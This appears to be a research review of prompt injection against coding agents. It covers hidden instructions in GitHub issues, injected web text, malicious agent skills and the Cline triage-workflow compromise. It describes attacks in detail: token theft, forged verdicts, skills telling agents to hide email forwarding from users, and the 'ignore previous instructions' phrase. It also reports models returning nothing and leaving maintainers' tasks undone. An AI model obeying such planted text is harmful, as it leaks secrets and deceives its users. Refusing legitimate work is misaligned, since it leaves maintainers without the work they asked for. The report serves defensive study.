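Orchestration is a project's use of hidden text to coordinate its own agents. In one project, several agents may be free to take the same task. An agent claims the task by posting a hidden comment, then waits eight seconds and rereads the discussion. The agent with the earliest claim takes the task. In other projects, a maintainer or an automated workflow leaves instructions for the AI reviewer.

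This is not an attack, because the people giving the instructions are the people running the agent. Owners, members and other project insiders wrote 94% of the orchestration findings, and the projects' own bots wrote another 3%. Nakibly and Babo also checked what reads each marker, and dropped more than 1,000 that only conventional software read or that had no reader they could find. They kept 533 markers that ordinary scripts read on behalf of agents, for example to decide which agent gets an issue. No model has to interpret those as instructions, so a stricter count would exclude them, leaving 1,748 findings, or about 12 per million items.

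Orchestration could still become a weakness, because the markers are plain text in a public discussion and anyone who can comment can type one. In ten projects, 47 of the markers record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. A forged marker would work only if the agent or script acted on it without checking who posted it. Nakibly and Babo did not audit the projects for this flaw, and they found no attack that copied a marker in use by a project.

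Between June and September 2026, the rate of hidden AI-directed text in new issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million. Nearly all of the increase came from orchestration, which rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million. The monthly numbers of attacks were 15, 5, 8 and 4, but one account posted 11 of June's 15 on a single day. Without those, the monthly numbers were 4, 5, 8 and 4, while the number of new items grew by 55%. The study therefore gives no sign that attacks on GitHub are becoming more common, although the numbers are too small to reveal a modest trend.

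Most of the defensive texts are meant to manage agents, but about 4% of those in the four-month collection are traps to catch them. One project, for example, asks any automated contributor to add three robot emojis to its pull request title. Content override has more varied purposes. About 40% of it sets the language, tone or format of a team's AI reviewer, and 6% is promotion. For example, one project asks every agent to add the project's advertising header to files, even in other people's projects.

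That request is similar to what the tea seller did to Ana. Nakibly and Babo acknowledge that some of their boundaries are judgement calls. Counting all the promotional texts as attacks would have raised the total from 43 to about 65, still fewer than one in two million items.

### The 43 attacks

Of the 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, 19 were attempts to steal secrets such as access tokens, 16 to use the agent for an unrelated task, and eight to make it give a false verdict, such as that an issue had already passed a security screen. In July 2026, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report about Gemini CLI. It contained hidden instructions telling the agent that checks for duplicate reports to put the workflow's access token where a later step might publish it.

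Some of the side jobs were much milder. The account responsible for 11 of June's attacks had filed the same issue in 11 of its own repositories, requiring any agent that took on the work to star and follow the account first. In another case, the owner of a small game on the chat service Discord has a coding agent build features that players request. One player requested a new command and added hidden instructions to make it award that player a million points and to keep the award secret during review.

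The total of 43 overstates the number of separate efforts. Nakibly and Babo's table of the attacks merges items posted on the same day with the same goal and target, which leaves 28 rows. Some of those rows probably share an author.

GitHub as a whole had one attack per 3.3 million items, but the risk was uneven. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Gemini CLI's repository received four between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and those four attacks fall within about 7,300 numbers. That is a rate of roughly one in 2,000, more than a thousand times the GitHub average.

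Many attackers had also prepared for the specific project they targeted. Twenty-four of the 43 attacks addressed a particular agent the project runs, usually the one that sorts new issues. Nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned from the project's workflow files.

Bounty hunters may have written some of the planted instructions. Several target projects pay rewards for security flaws, and six of the attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran. The accounts that planted the instructions were also not disposable, and those that still exist have a median age of 2.8 years. Nakibly and Babo count the six as attacks because the services can receive real secrets and anyone can claim to be testing. They excluded 11 other probes that were harmless and clearly labelled. Excluding the six as well would reduce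 the total to 37.

The four attacks in READMEs consist of two texts, each found in a repository and a renamed copy of it. The first was an instruction for language models to buy a particular digital token, and the second was an instruction for coding agents to complete a long setup without asking the user for confirmation. Whoever wrote the second may only have wanted to save people time, but it removes the user's chance to refuse. Nakibly and Babo also scanned the READMEs of 250,000 repositories created in one week of October 2026, in case attackers preferred obscure new projects, and found no attacks.

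On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Eight had disappeared, including the seven star-and-follow issues, which their author had removed. Only one of the targeted projects had deleted an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent that searches old issues can still read it.

### Whether any agent obeyed

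The study records what people wrote but not what agents did next. Nakibly and Babo do mention one live agent that complied with hidden text, but the text was a project's harmless request that agents state their tool and model when filling in its form.

To estimate whether the attacks could work, they tested all 43 on five current models. Each model played the kind of agent that the attack targeted and had four imitation tools, so its tool calls had no real effect. They ran each item once with the hidden text and once without it, and counted an attack as successful only if the model took the unwanted action with the hidden text but not without it.

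| Model | Obeyed, of 43 | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict succeeded against Luna, as did four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Seven of these eight successes were against an agent that sorts issues. Nakibly and Babo argue that small, fast models like Luna are the natural choice for agents that run on every new issue, so the weakest model may often be used for the most exposed job.

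The zeros are limited evidence that the models can resist these attacks. Each model had one try at each attack, and a model that obeyed such texts 5% of the time would still have about an 11% chance of obeying none of 43. The researchers judged only the first response, so they could not detect attacks that need several steps. Their instructions to the models also only approximated those of the real projects. Sonnet and Opus often resisted by returning nothing, which stopped the attack but left the maintainer's task undone. Opus also returned nothing in six runs after the researchers had removed the hidden text.

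No model followed the planted instructions once HTML comments were removed, which supports GitHub's decision to strip those comments for its Copilot agent. But the same filter would also disable every project's orchestration markers, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text only when an outsider wrote it.

### Who plants instructions on websites

Two large studies have looked for planted instructions on the wider web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched for 3,963 known phrases across 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. They reviewed the matches in groups or one by one. They also queried Censys and Shodan, search engines for machines connected to the internet, and confirmed 15,387 injections across the three sources.

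A rate can be calculated only for Common Crawl, because the team searched the other two sources for the phrases themselves and has no comparable total for them. Common Crawl supplied 12,075 of the injections, or about 10 per million addresses. Nakibly and Babo report roughly 13 per million for the web, apparently because they divided the injections from all three sources by the 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl alone. Both figures are of the same order as GitHub's 16 per million, but the similarity may be a coincidence, because the GitHub study counted hidden text in any wording and the web study counted known phrases.

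The injections in Common Crawl came from three kinds of author:

| Who wrote the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| People who supply content, such as job advertisements | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Visitors, for example in comments | 220 | 127 | 81 |

A host is roughly one website. The page and host counts differ so much because an operator can put the same instruction on thousands of pages with one site-wide setting. More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with each page but browsers don't display. For operators, the 179 hosts are therefore the better measure of how many people are doing this. For job advertisements, the page count is better because many independent authors post on a single jobs site.

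Most people who wrote these injections wanted to get rid of automated readers. Khodayari and colleagues labelled 8,894 of the 15,387 injections as attempts to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. They labelled 4,093 as attempts to protect personal or copyrighted material and 3,096 as attempts to expose bots, with some serving more than one purpose. Only 13 injections, on ten hosts, were attempts to extract secrets or a model's standing instructions.

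The team also reports that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and that 99% of them tell the model to abandon its current task. Both findings are partly due to the method, since a search for variants of "ignore previous instructions" will mostly return texts that tell a model to ignore its instructions, and these texts will tend to be similar.

### The trials in which compliance peaked at 8%

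Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections work. They took 100 different injections, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise the page in four formats, for 5,200 trials. They checked every answer by hand.

The models followed the injected text in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The widely quoted 8% is the rate for the three smallest models when they received the page as plain text. Across all 13 models, the rate was 3.9% with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML included, and 0.2% with the server's complete response.

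The researchers' explanation is that the code reveals which text the page hides from human readers, whereas in plain text the injection looks like any other sentence. That seems plausible, but errors also contributed to the low rates. About a fifth of the HTML trials and a quarter of the complete-response trials ended in an error, typically because the page was too long for the model. The plain-text rates may also be understated, because text in an HTTP header normally disappears when software reduces a page to plain text. In some of those trials, the model may never have received the injection.

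Recognising an injection did not always protect the model. In six trials it pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

These trials measure what a model writes in a summary. None of the models had tools, so even the 8% isn't an estimate of how often a coding agent would run a command or send away a file.

### Google's crawl study and its 32%

In April 2026 Google published its own search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions hold two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched for popular phrases, used Gemini to check whether the text was out of place on the page, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, requests to keep AI systems away and some helpful guidance, such as a request to add context to summaries. They also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete files.

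The malicious texts were crude, and Google's researchers thought most of the people who wrote them were experimenting or joking. Google's researchers saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. The security company Forcepoint reported its own search in the same week and, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, did not find sophisticated coordinated campaigns either. Forcepoint did find instructions for making payments, and templates that recurred across several domains. Its researchers took the recurring templates as a sign of organised tools, but copying could explain them just as well.

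Google's most quoted result is a 32% increase in its malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the increase could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each edition. Since one operator can add an instruction to an entire site, a few new sites could produce a 32% rise in pages. The figure is reasonable evidence that interest in such attacks did not fade that winter, but weak evidence of how many people are involved.

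### What the searches could miss

All these counts are lower bounds. The GitHub study and the web studies have different blind spots:

| Kind of text | GitHub study | Web studies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in plain view | Excluded | Found if they contain a known phrase |
| Unfamiliar wording | Found if hidden and the models recognise it | Mostly missed |
| Private repositories and pages behind a login | Not covered | Not covered |
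| Text removed before collection | Missed | Missed |
| Text served only to AI agents | Missed if it is on a linked site | Missed |
| Logs and MCP results | Not covered | Not covered |

The largest gap in the GitHub study is probably its omission of visible text. The "Comment and Control" attack on Claude Code used the title of a pull request, which everyone can see, so the study would not have counted it. The study also does not cover the coding-rule files that AIShellJack used. The failed phrase search covered both visible and hidden text, so it offers a weak check. It produced seven genuine matches in a month, so visible injections in well-known wording were not common. But it would have missed an instruction written in the attacker's own words to look like a normal part of a bug report, which is the kind a sensible attacker would write.

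Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published by the security company Palo Alto Networks in March 2026, describes web pages with planted instructions that a phrase search would miss. One page advertised military glasses in what Unit 42 considers a scam, and it contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Some used look-alike letters from other alphabets or split a sentence across several parts of the page. Others appeared only after a program on the page had run for a while, so an archived copy would contain code but no readable instruction. Another site, which impersonated a betting company, put its instruction in the footer in ordinary text.

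Google's finding of low sophistication therefore applies to texts a phrase search can catch. Unit 42, which sells protection against these attacks, describes them as "actively weaponized" but knows of no confirmed case in which one worked against a real ad-checking system. Its examples show that some attackers put more effort into their attacks than Google saw, but not how many do.

Deleted attacks are harder to count. An agent that sorts new issues may read one within minutes, and the issue's author can then edit out the hidden text. If that happened before the researchers collected the issue, the study would miss the attack. The persistence of the 34 attacks doesn't show that such deletions are rare, because the researchers could only follow texts that had survived long enough for them to find. The web study could also have missed injections that were removed before its crawl. Khodayari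 and colleagues found that about two thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already had an injection then. But in January 2026, three months after the crawl, they revisited the injections embedded in page elements and found that about a third had gone.

A website can also show one version of a page to AI agents and another to everyone else, including the archive's crawler. An attacker can't do this in a GitHub issue, because GitHub gives every reader the same raw text, but the issue can link to a site that does.

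Public searches can't cover private repositories. Strangers normally can't open issues there, which rules out the method used in 39 of the 43 attacks. Outside text still gets in through software libraries, copied bug reports and web pages, but nobody outside the organisation can count it.

The same is true of logs and MCP results. Tenet's false error reports, for example, never appeared on a public page. Only Sentry, its customers or the companies that run the agents could measure how often agents receive such reports.

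### Why web pages are a weak proxy for what coding agents read

Although the web studies cover many pages, they don't give a good estimate of the threat to coding agents, because the instructions on those pages were mostly written for other systems. Khodayari and colleagues judged that the main targets were programs that collect text from websites, followed by AI search engines. Fewer were aimed at customer-support and recruitment systems. A request to produce random numbers may spoil a scraper's data, but it would do little to a coding agent beyond interrupting its work.

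Coding agents also spend much of their time on material that a web archive doesn't represent well, such as project files, error messages and command output. When they do go online, they probably favour documentation and other well-known technical sites. The web study found lower injection rates among the 10,000 most popular sites than among less popular ones. More than half of the injections were in HTTP headers, which a tool that passes only page content to the agent would discard. Crawls of ordinary web pages are also poor evidence about the registries from which developers download skills, where attackers can reach an agent more directly.

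Web and GitHub injections also differ in who plants them. On the web, four fifths of the injections in Common Crawl came from the site's own operator, who was usually trying to influence visiting machines. On GitHub, apart from the 11 star-and-follow issues, nearly all the attacks came from outsiders writing to a project whose agent might hold the project's access tokens. The closest equivalent on the web is text that visitors leave in comments, which accounts for 220 of the 12,075 injections.

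## Malicious skills in public registries

Researchers have found hundreds of malicious skills in the public registries where people download them, whereas few of the instructions planted on GitHub and the web are hostile. Most of these skills are ordinary malware, and only a small share clearly depend on a model following instructions written by a stranger.

### How a skill reaches an agent

A skill's instructions and a short description are in a text file called SKILL.md. The user typically finds a skill in a registry and copies its folder, including any scripts, to the place where the agent looks for skills. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) explain in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* that the agent at first sees only the skill's name, location and description. When a request seems to match the skill, the agent can load the full instructions and run the scripts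 with the user's permissions.

A skill therefore contains both software and instructions, and an attacker can use either. Malicious code in a script works like any other downloaded malware once the agent runs it. A malicious instruction in SKILL.md works only if a model follows it. Etteib and colleagues point out that separating trusted instructions from outside text doesn't help here, because a skill consists of outside instructions that the agent is supposed to follow, and the harmful ones are trusted as much as the useful ones. Unit 42 adds that a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

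The sites skills.rest and skillsmp.com list skills they find by crawling GitHub, while developers publish to ClawHub directly, using a GitHub account. ClawHub serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that, according to VirusTotal (2026), runs on the user's own machine and can execute commands and handle files there. OpenClaw is a general assistant, so attacks on its users are only indirect evidence about coding agents. But Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI use the same kind of skill, and Trend Micro found malicious skills from ClawHub on other skill sites.

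### 157 malicious skills among 98,380

The most careful measurement comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a different team from the one behind AIShellJack. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com and narrowed them down:

| Stage | Skills left |
|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 |
| Matched a suspicious pattern in the text or code | 4,287 |
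| Did something suspicious when run | 762 |
| Judged malicious by both reviewers | 157 |

The researchers ran each of the 4,287 candidates in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic and file use. A skill went to manual review if, for example, it sent a fake key to an outside server. Two researchers then reviewed it independently, and both had to rate it at least probably malicious for it to count. Most of the 605 skills they ruled out at this stage were legitimate tools, such as password managers and software for authorised security tests.

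The result is 0.16%, or about one skill in 630. The researchers call this a lower bound, partly because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and a skill that waits longer would look harmless. They re-examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed and 93.2% contained "dormant triggers" that had not activated. If only the 1.9% are malicious, the total rises to about 235 skills, or 0.24%. If every dormant trigger is malicious too, it rises to about 4,100, or just over 4%. The upper figure is unlikely, because code that waits for some condition is often harmless.

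The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. Liu, Chen and colleagues treat this as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious, but a registry has little reason to keep a skill that security researchers call malicious, even if its own staff are unsure.

Of the 157 skills, 118 downloaded and ran outside code, 107 targeted credentials and 90 sent data out. One that posed as a calculator gave the attacker remote control of the machine. One actor made 85 of the skills. Each impersonated a different brand and included the same 26 lines of text assuring users that their credentials were safe.

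The researchers describe two main types of malicious skill: 110 "Data Thieves", which download and run code, and 16 "Agent Hijackers", which override the agent's instructions. Another eight skills do both. One email skill makes the agent copy every message to the attacker and instructs it to hide this from the user.

Agent Hijackers make up a tenth of all 157 skills, but about a fifth of the 72 from other actors than the prolific one. The overall share is lower because at least 83 of the prolific actor's 85 skills download outside code, so they can't be Agent Hijackers by this definition.

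### ClawHub and the fake prerequisite

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assembled 703 malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts for *MalSkillBench*. They started from public reports, looked for other skills by the same accounts, and recovered deleted ones from version histories. The collection doesn't include a count of harmless skills, so it can't show what fraction of skills are malicious. It may also make attacks look more concentrated in a few accounts than they are, because they looked for more skills from accounts that researchers had already caught.

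Of the 703 skills, 607 (86.3%) rely on a fake prerequisite, a supposedly required program that is actually malware. Two accounts published 569 of the skills, and 247 of the 703 belong to one campaign to steal cryptocurrency. The benchmark contains 3,944 malicious skills, but the researchers generated 3,214 of them to test detectors, so the total isn't a count of attacks.

The security company Koi (2026) named the largest ClawHub campaign ClawHavoc. The attackers disguised the malicious skills as wallet trackers, YouTube tools and software updaters. The documentation had instructions for Mac users to copy a script from a web page and run it. The script installed Atomic Stealer, malware that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

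Antivirus software can recognise much of this. In tests by Guo and colleagues, a service that combines many antivirus engines flagged 87.9% of the 703 skills but only 21.6% of the full benchmark, which includes many generated attacks that contain only instructions.

### Where "20% of the registry" comes from

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Cisco, that the ClawHavoc campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry. The percentage seems to come from Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* (2026). In February, the company's automated scan flagged almost 900 skills, or nearly 20% of ClawHub's packages. Its researchers examined about 400 closely and attributed just over 300 skills to ClawHavoc. Someone evidently attributed all the flagged skills to that campaign.

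Other counts from the same month are lower. *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?*, a Bitdefender press release carried by KBI Media, puts the malicious share at about 17% in early February. Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and 824 among more than 10,700 by 16 February. The security company Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) counts 76 confirmed malicious payloads in 3,984 skills, nearly all of them from ClawHub.

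| Source | Where and when | Skills | Malicious | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | ClawHub, February 2026 | About 5,000 | Almost 900 | Nearly 20% | Automated scan |
| Koi | ClawHub, before 16 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | A researcher checked each finding |
| Koi | ClawHub, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% | Continued scanning |
| *Technical Report* | Mostly ClawHub, February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Manual confirmation |
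| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Observed behaviour and two reviewers |
| Etteib and colleagues | Three marketplaces, 2026 | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% | Automated scan, then two reviewers |

The choice of registry accounts for much of the gap between 20% and 0.16%. The attackers in these campaigns uploaded to ClawHub in bulk. Bitdefender found one account with 354 malicious packages, about 7% of a registry of 5,000. By contrast, skills.rest and skillsmp.com contained tens of thousands of skills from ordinary GitHub projects.

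The date of each count matters because ClawHub grew quickly. Between Koi's two counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled while their share fell by a third. When Etteib and colleagues scanned 30,228 ClawHub skills, they confirmed 48 as malicious, which happens to be 0.16% again. But they set their detector to flag only the clearest cases, and in laboratory tests at that setting it found about half of the skills with injected instructions.

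The totals also differ because the sources defined malicious skills differently. Bitdefender's total includes skills that its software flagged but nobody examined closely, whereas Liu, Chen and colleagues counted a skill only if it behaved suspiciously and two reviewers agreed. Snyk's figure of 76 is so far below Koi's that the two companies were probably counting different things. Snyk may have counted distinct payloads, and Koi every skill that delivers them.

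Snyk's headline figures also depend on what counts as prompt injection or as malicious. In the title of a 2026 post, Snyk reports prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. According to a summary by AI Productivity, 1,467 skills, or 36.82%, had a security flaw of any severity, and only 2.6% contained prompt injection. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* states that careless handling of credentials does not by itself make a skill malicious.

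Adding the counts together would be a mistake, since Trend Micro reports a high degree of overlap between its malicious skills and Koi's 341.

### How much of it is prompt injection

The studies give very different answers:

| Source | Malicious skills | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 703 | 1.7% (12 skills) | Main behaviour targets the agent's goals, identity or rules |
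| Etteib and colleagues | 82 disguised as harmless | 2% (two skills) | Main goal is prompt injection |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 157 | 15% (24 skills) | Overrides the agent's instructions, with or without downloaded code |
| Snyk, as summarised by AI Productivity | 76 | 91% | Prompt injection is present |

The low figures come from sorting skills by the attacker's goal, which can hide how the attack works. Etteib and colleagues describe a skill, presented as a way to prepare a project for deployment, that collects every password and key file in the project and uploads them without asking. They class it as credential theft, but if the agent does this because SKILL.md tells it to, the attack works by prompt injection. The 91% figure can overstate the role of prompt injection, because a skill can contain an injected instruction and still do its damage through ordinary malware.

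Fake prerequisites are the hardest to classify because either the user or the agent may install them. In Koi's account the user installs the malware, and Snyk wrote of a similar case that "the user executes the code, not the agent". The skill may still use the agent to deceive the user. Bitdefender describes ClawHavoc skills that make the agent display a false error message with a command to copy. If the agent installs the prerequisite itself, the installation request in SKILL.md becomes an injected instruction. Guo and colleagues allow for installation by either the user or the agent, and Ou and colleagues cite a "DeepSeek-Claw" skill that, according to the EU cybersecurity service CERT-EU, tricked both developers and agents.

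Researchers examined the skills, not the installations, so they can't tell how often an agent installed the fake prerequisites on its own. Skills that clearly need the model to act against its user are a small minority in the three academic studies. Prompt injection's total share could be much larger if agents often install the prerequisites themselves.

Attackers may favour malware over malicious instructions because it is more dependable. When Guo and colleagues generated skills for their benchmark, 94.5% of the code-based attacks passed their checks, compared with 75.8% of the instruction-based ones. An instruction also passed if the agent recognised it and refused, so these aren't attack success rates.

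### Legitimate skills with broad reach

A skill can be risky without being malicious. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 listings from skillsmp.com and ClawHub in July and August 2026. Half showed signs that they could run commands, and 13% showed signs that they could reach credentials. Seven in ten had at least one capability the researchers consider elevated. Only about one in twenty received a suspicious or malicious verdict, and that verdict is a score based on a language model's analysis, which people had only partly checked.

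Installing a skill gives the agent no new permissions, but it lets the skill's author direct how the agent uses the ones it has. An author can also list tools that the agent may use without asking. In at least one major agent, this list removes approval prompts for those tools but does not restrict the agent to them. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with readable settings declared any tools, and 59% of those 770 understated what the skill could do.

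Such a skill could make an attack easier, though it is not an attack itself. If it pre-approves command-line use, an attack through a stranger's issue that later reaches the same agent may face one fewer obstacle at step five.

### What a listing proves, and what a download count doesn't

The registries skills.rest and skillsmp.com crawl GitHub, so they can list a skill that its author never submitted and may not have wanted anyone to install. Of the 131 malicious skills that Etteib and colleagues confirmed, 49 made their purpose obvious, often with words like "stealer" in the title. The researchers suspect that people distributed such skills for testing. They classed another 80 flagged skills as offensive security tools and excluded 121 disputed cases from the total.

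The publisher named in the registry may also be a victim. Bitdefender found an account dating from 2016 that had uploaded both clean and malicious skills, which it considers a typical sign of a hijacked account.

Disguise and working infrastructure are better evidence of intent, and publishing a skill with both is an attempted attack even if nobody installs it. When Koi contacted the server behind a skill for searching a prediction market, the server sent back a program that would have given the attacker control of the machine. Etteib and colleagues also found five groups of skills whose apparently unrelated authors shared live infrastructure.

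Download counts are a poor measure of victims. ClawHub shows downloads, but skillsmp.com shows stars, which people can give without installing anything. Security companies that scan a whole registry may inflate the count, and an attacker can download a skill repeatedly to make it look popular. Even after a genuine download, the user still has to make a request that activates the skill, and a fake prerequisite works only if the user installs it. The count can also be too low because it leaves out copies on other sites.

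Counting victims would require evidence from infected machines or stolen accounts. Bitdefender's data from business customers shows employees running OpenClaw on company computers, which is evidence of exposure, but its advisory includes no count of infections.

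## Incidents in which attackers used coding agents

A planted instruction or a malicious skill is evidence of what an attacker prepared, but not of whether it harmed anyone. Incident reports start with something that went wrong on a real system, and investigators work back to the cause. They can usually establish the harm, but have more difficulty finding out whether a model followed injected instructions, because the agent's session may have left no public record.

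Press reports often describe an incident as prompt injection just because it involved an AI tool and a malicious prompt. The agent's part in these incidents varies a great deal:

| The agent's part | What happened | Steps of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text steered it | The agent read an outsider's text while working for someone else and obeyed it, and harm followed | All six |
| It received injected text, but the attack failed | The model refused, or a control stopped the action | One and two, sometimes more |
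| Malware called it | Malicious code was already running on the machine and gave the agent orders, as its user would | None, because the attacker got in another way |
| It carried malware | A package or extension for an agent, or posing as one, contained ordinary malicious code | None, because no model had to be deceived |

A model that always ignored instructions in untrusted text would prevent only the incidents in which injected text steered the agent. It would do little against a malicious program that starts the agent, and nothing against a fake extension that steals passwords without using a model.

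### The weakness in Cline's issue triage

The compromise of Cline, an open-source coding agent, in early 2026 is the best candidate for a complete six-step attack. Cline's developers, the security researcher who found the weakness, and several outside investigators all published accounts, so readers can check most of the steps separately.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue on the project's GitHub page and wrote a first response. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could start this workflow by opening an issue. The workflow copied the issue's title straight into Claude's instructions, and Claude could run commands without anyone's approval.

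The triage workflow, which strangers could influence, had limited permissions. It could read the project's code and write to issues, and the only secret it could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's service. But GitHub shares a cache of temporary files among a project's workflows, and Cline's nightly release workflow, which had the tokens for publishing Cline, reused files from that cache. Anyone who controlled the triage workflow could therefore leave altered files in the cache for the release workflow to run.

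The tokens used to publish the nightly test releases could also publish final releases, because the registries tie a token to a publisher or a package and don't distinguish test releases from final ones.

Khan tested the injection on a copy of Cline's repository. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the injected instructions in every attempt, but Khan doesn't say how many he made. He reproduced only the first stage, in which the triage workflow runs a stranger's command. He described the rest of the attack but didn't carry it out on Cline.

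He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company over the next five weeks. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes, according to its own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026).

### From the issue title to the publishing token

By then someone else had tried the attack. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from GH Archive. A stranger had opened it on Cline's live repository on 28 January, with injected text in the title that closely resembled Khan's. About five minutes later the stranger closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Bargury thinks the stranger found the text in Khan's test copy, which Khan had left public.

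The recovered issue proves that someone attempted the attack but not that Claude obeyed, and neither Bargury nor Rizwan reproduces a log of that run. Bargury writes in one place that he couldn't recover the script that the injected text would have led to, and in another that he had.

There is good indirect evidence that the injection worked. Claude had obeyed similar text in all of Khan's tests of the same workflow. Then, between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a sign of his own publicly available cache-tampering tool. He concluded that somebody had apparently tampered with Cline's cache. He called the method of entry "unclear", but considered the triage workflow the most obvious path.

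On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working credentials for publishing Cline on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and on Open VSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials. In fact, Cline's staff had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They had checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but the page didn't display the exposed one.

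On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

Cline says explicitly that the exposed token was used to publish the release, but is less explicit about how the token leaked. Rizwan describes what an attacker "could" do through the triage workflow and credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly jobs, but never says outright that the thief used injection. *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, an analysis by the software security company SafeDep, notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses the phrase "reportedly exploited". By contrast, an article quoted on the technology news site LWN (2026) presents the injected issue title as the established cause.

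Injection is still by far the most likely explanation. Someone planted the text, the release jobs showed signs of tampering within days, and those jobs had access to the token that later published the release. If the token was stolen another way, for example from a maintainer's computer, the timing would have to be a coincidence. This is still an inference, which Cline could probably confirm or rule out by publishing the log from 28 January, if it still has one.

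### What the unauthorised release did

The release added one instruction to the installation process, to install OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent served by the ClawHub registry. Cline compared the package file by file with the previous version and found the program itself identical. SafeDep also found only one change.

Accounts differ on whether this was harmful. Rizwan writes that Cline delivered no malicious code, because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. The security advisory, reproduced as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, rates the severity as low. OSV also lists the same release as malware in a separate entry, *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026). Both descriptions are defensible. OpenClaw was not written as malware, but the Cline installer secretly added an agent that can run commands on users' machines, as malware would.

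The security company StepSecurity took the most serious view. In *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, Likhith (2026) argues that OpenClaw gives an attacker a lasting foothold because it runs a permanent background service. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), rated the impact as low because the release neither installed nor started that service. Plate's argument is stronger because it concerns what this release did, whereas Likhith describes what OpenClaw can do once somebody has set it up.

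Likhith also mentions a critical flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the release installed the latest version available on 17 February, which should have contained the fix.

### What 4,000 downloads measure

StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but the release remained the current version for about eight hours. npm recorded roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Likhith. A headline shared on LWN described the downloads as "4,000 Developer Machines".

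As with skills, not every download is an installation, because automated build systems and security companies also fetch packages. But some people did install it. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, which reposts coverage from The Hacker News, quotes Microsoft's report of a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. No source gives the number of affected machines, but it was probably fewer than 4,000.

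These users installed an altered Cline package that carried unwanted software; none of them suffered a prompt injection through their own copies of Cline. If injection caused the theft, its direct victim was Cline's own repository, and the users were harmed indirectly. Reports of 4,000 victims of prompt injection are therefore wrong about both the number and the cause.

The harm could have been much worse. The stolen credentials may at first have also allowed someone to publish Cline's editor extension. Khan cites Cline's claim of five million installs, a figure that mostly applies to the extension. Cline replaced the extension's publishing tokens on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised versions of the extension.

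### Which links hold

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could get text to an agent that ran commands | Documented | Khan's disclosure and Cline's admission |
| Someone placed injected text on the live repository | Documented | Issue recovered from GH Archive |
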